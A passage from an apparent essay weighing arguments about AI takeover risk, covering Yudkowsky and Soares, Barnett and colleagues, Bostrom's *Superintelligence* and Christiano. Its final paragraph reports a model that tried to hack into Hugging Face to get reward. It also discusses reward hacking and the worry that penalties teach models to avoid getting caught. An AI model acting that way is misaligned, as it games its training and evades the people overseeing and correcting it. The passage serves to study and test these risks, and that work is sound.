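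One part of the book's argument is hard to test. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers must align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill everyone, and that their methods must then work the first time they are used on one that is. Nobody can safely run that experiment. Barnett and colleagues answer that AI systems will pass through many intermediate stages between powerless and able to take over the world, so people will have time to notice and correct problems. They give Microsoft as an example from the middle of that range, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't easily take over the world. The difficulty of testing the final step makes it hard to justify near certainty that the step would be either disastrous or safe, but it doesn't make the argument false.

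An earlier round of the dispute concerned Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence* rejects the charge that the book is unfalsifiable as a misunderstanding of falsifiability, but sensibly concedes that the book would have been more impressive if it had made bold near-term predictions that came true. By that standard, the book was weakly unfalsifiable, like almost all books.

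The two sides could make such predictions now. An incident alone may not show which side is right. Christiano mentions a model that tried to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get reward, and he thinks an attempted takeover would need only similar behaviour from a smarter system. But Barnett and colleagues had also named reward hacking, in which a model gains reward without doing the intended task, as a plausible risk. The two sides disagree more clearly about what happens after developers correct a fault. The critics say that repeated correction has made models far more controllable since GPT-1. Christiano fears that penalties teach models to avoid getting caught, and thinks evidence from the last few years has made this look more likely. Developers could penalise cheating in one set of tests and measure it in another that the model cannot recognise as a test. If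 cheating fell only in the first set as models became more capable, that would be evidence against the critics' view. An equal fall in both would be evidence against Christiano's.
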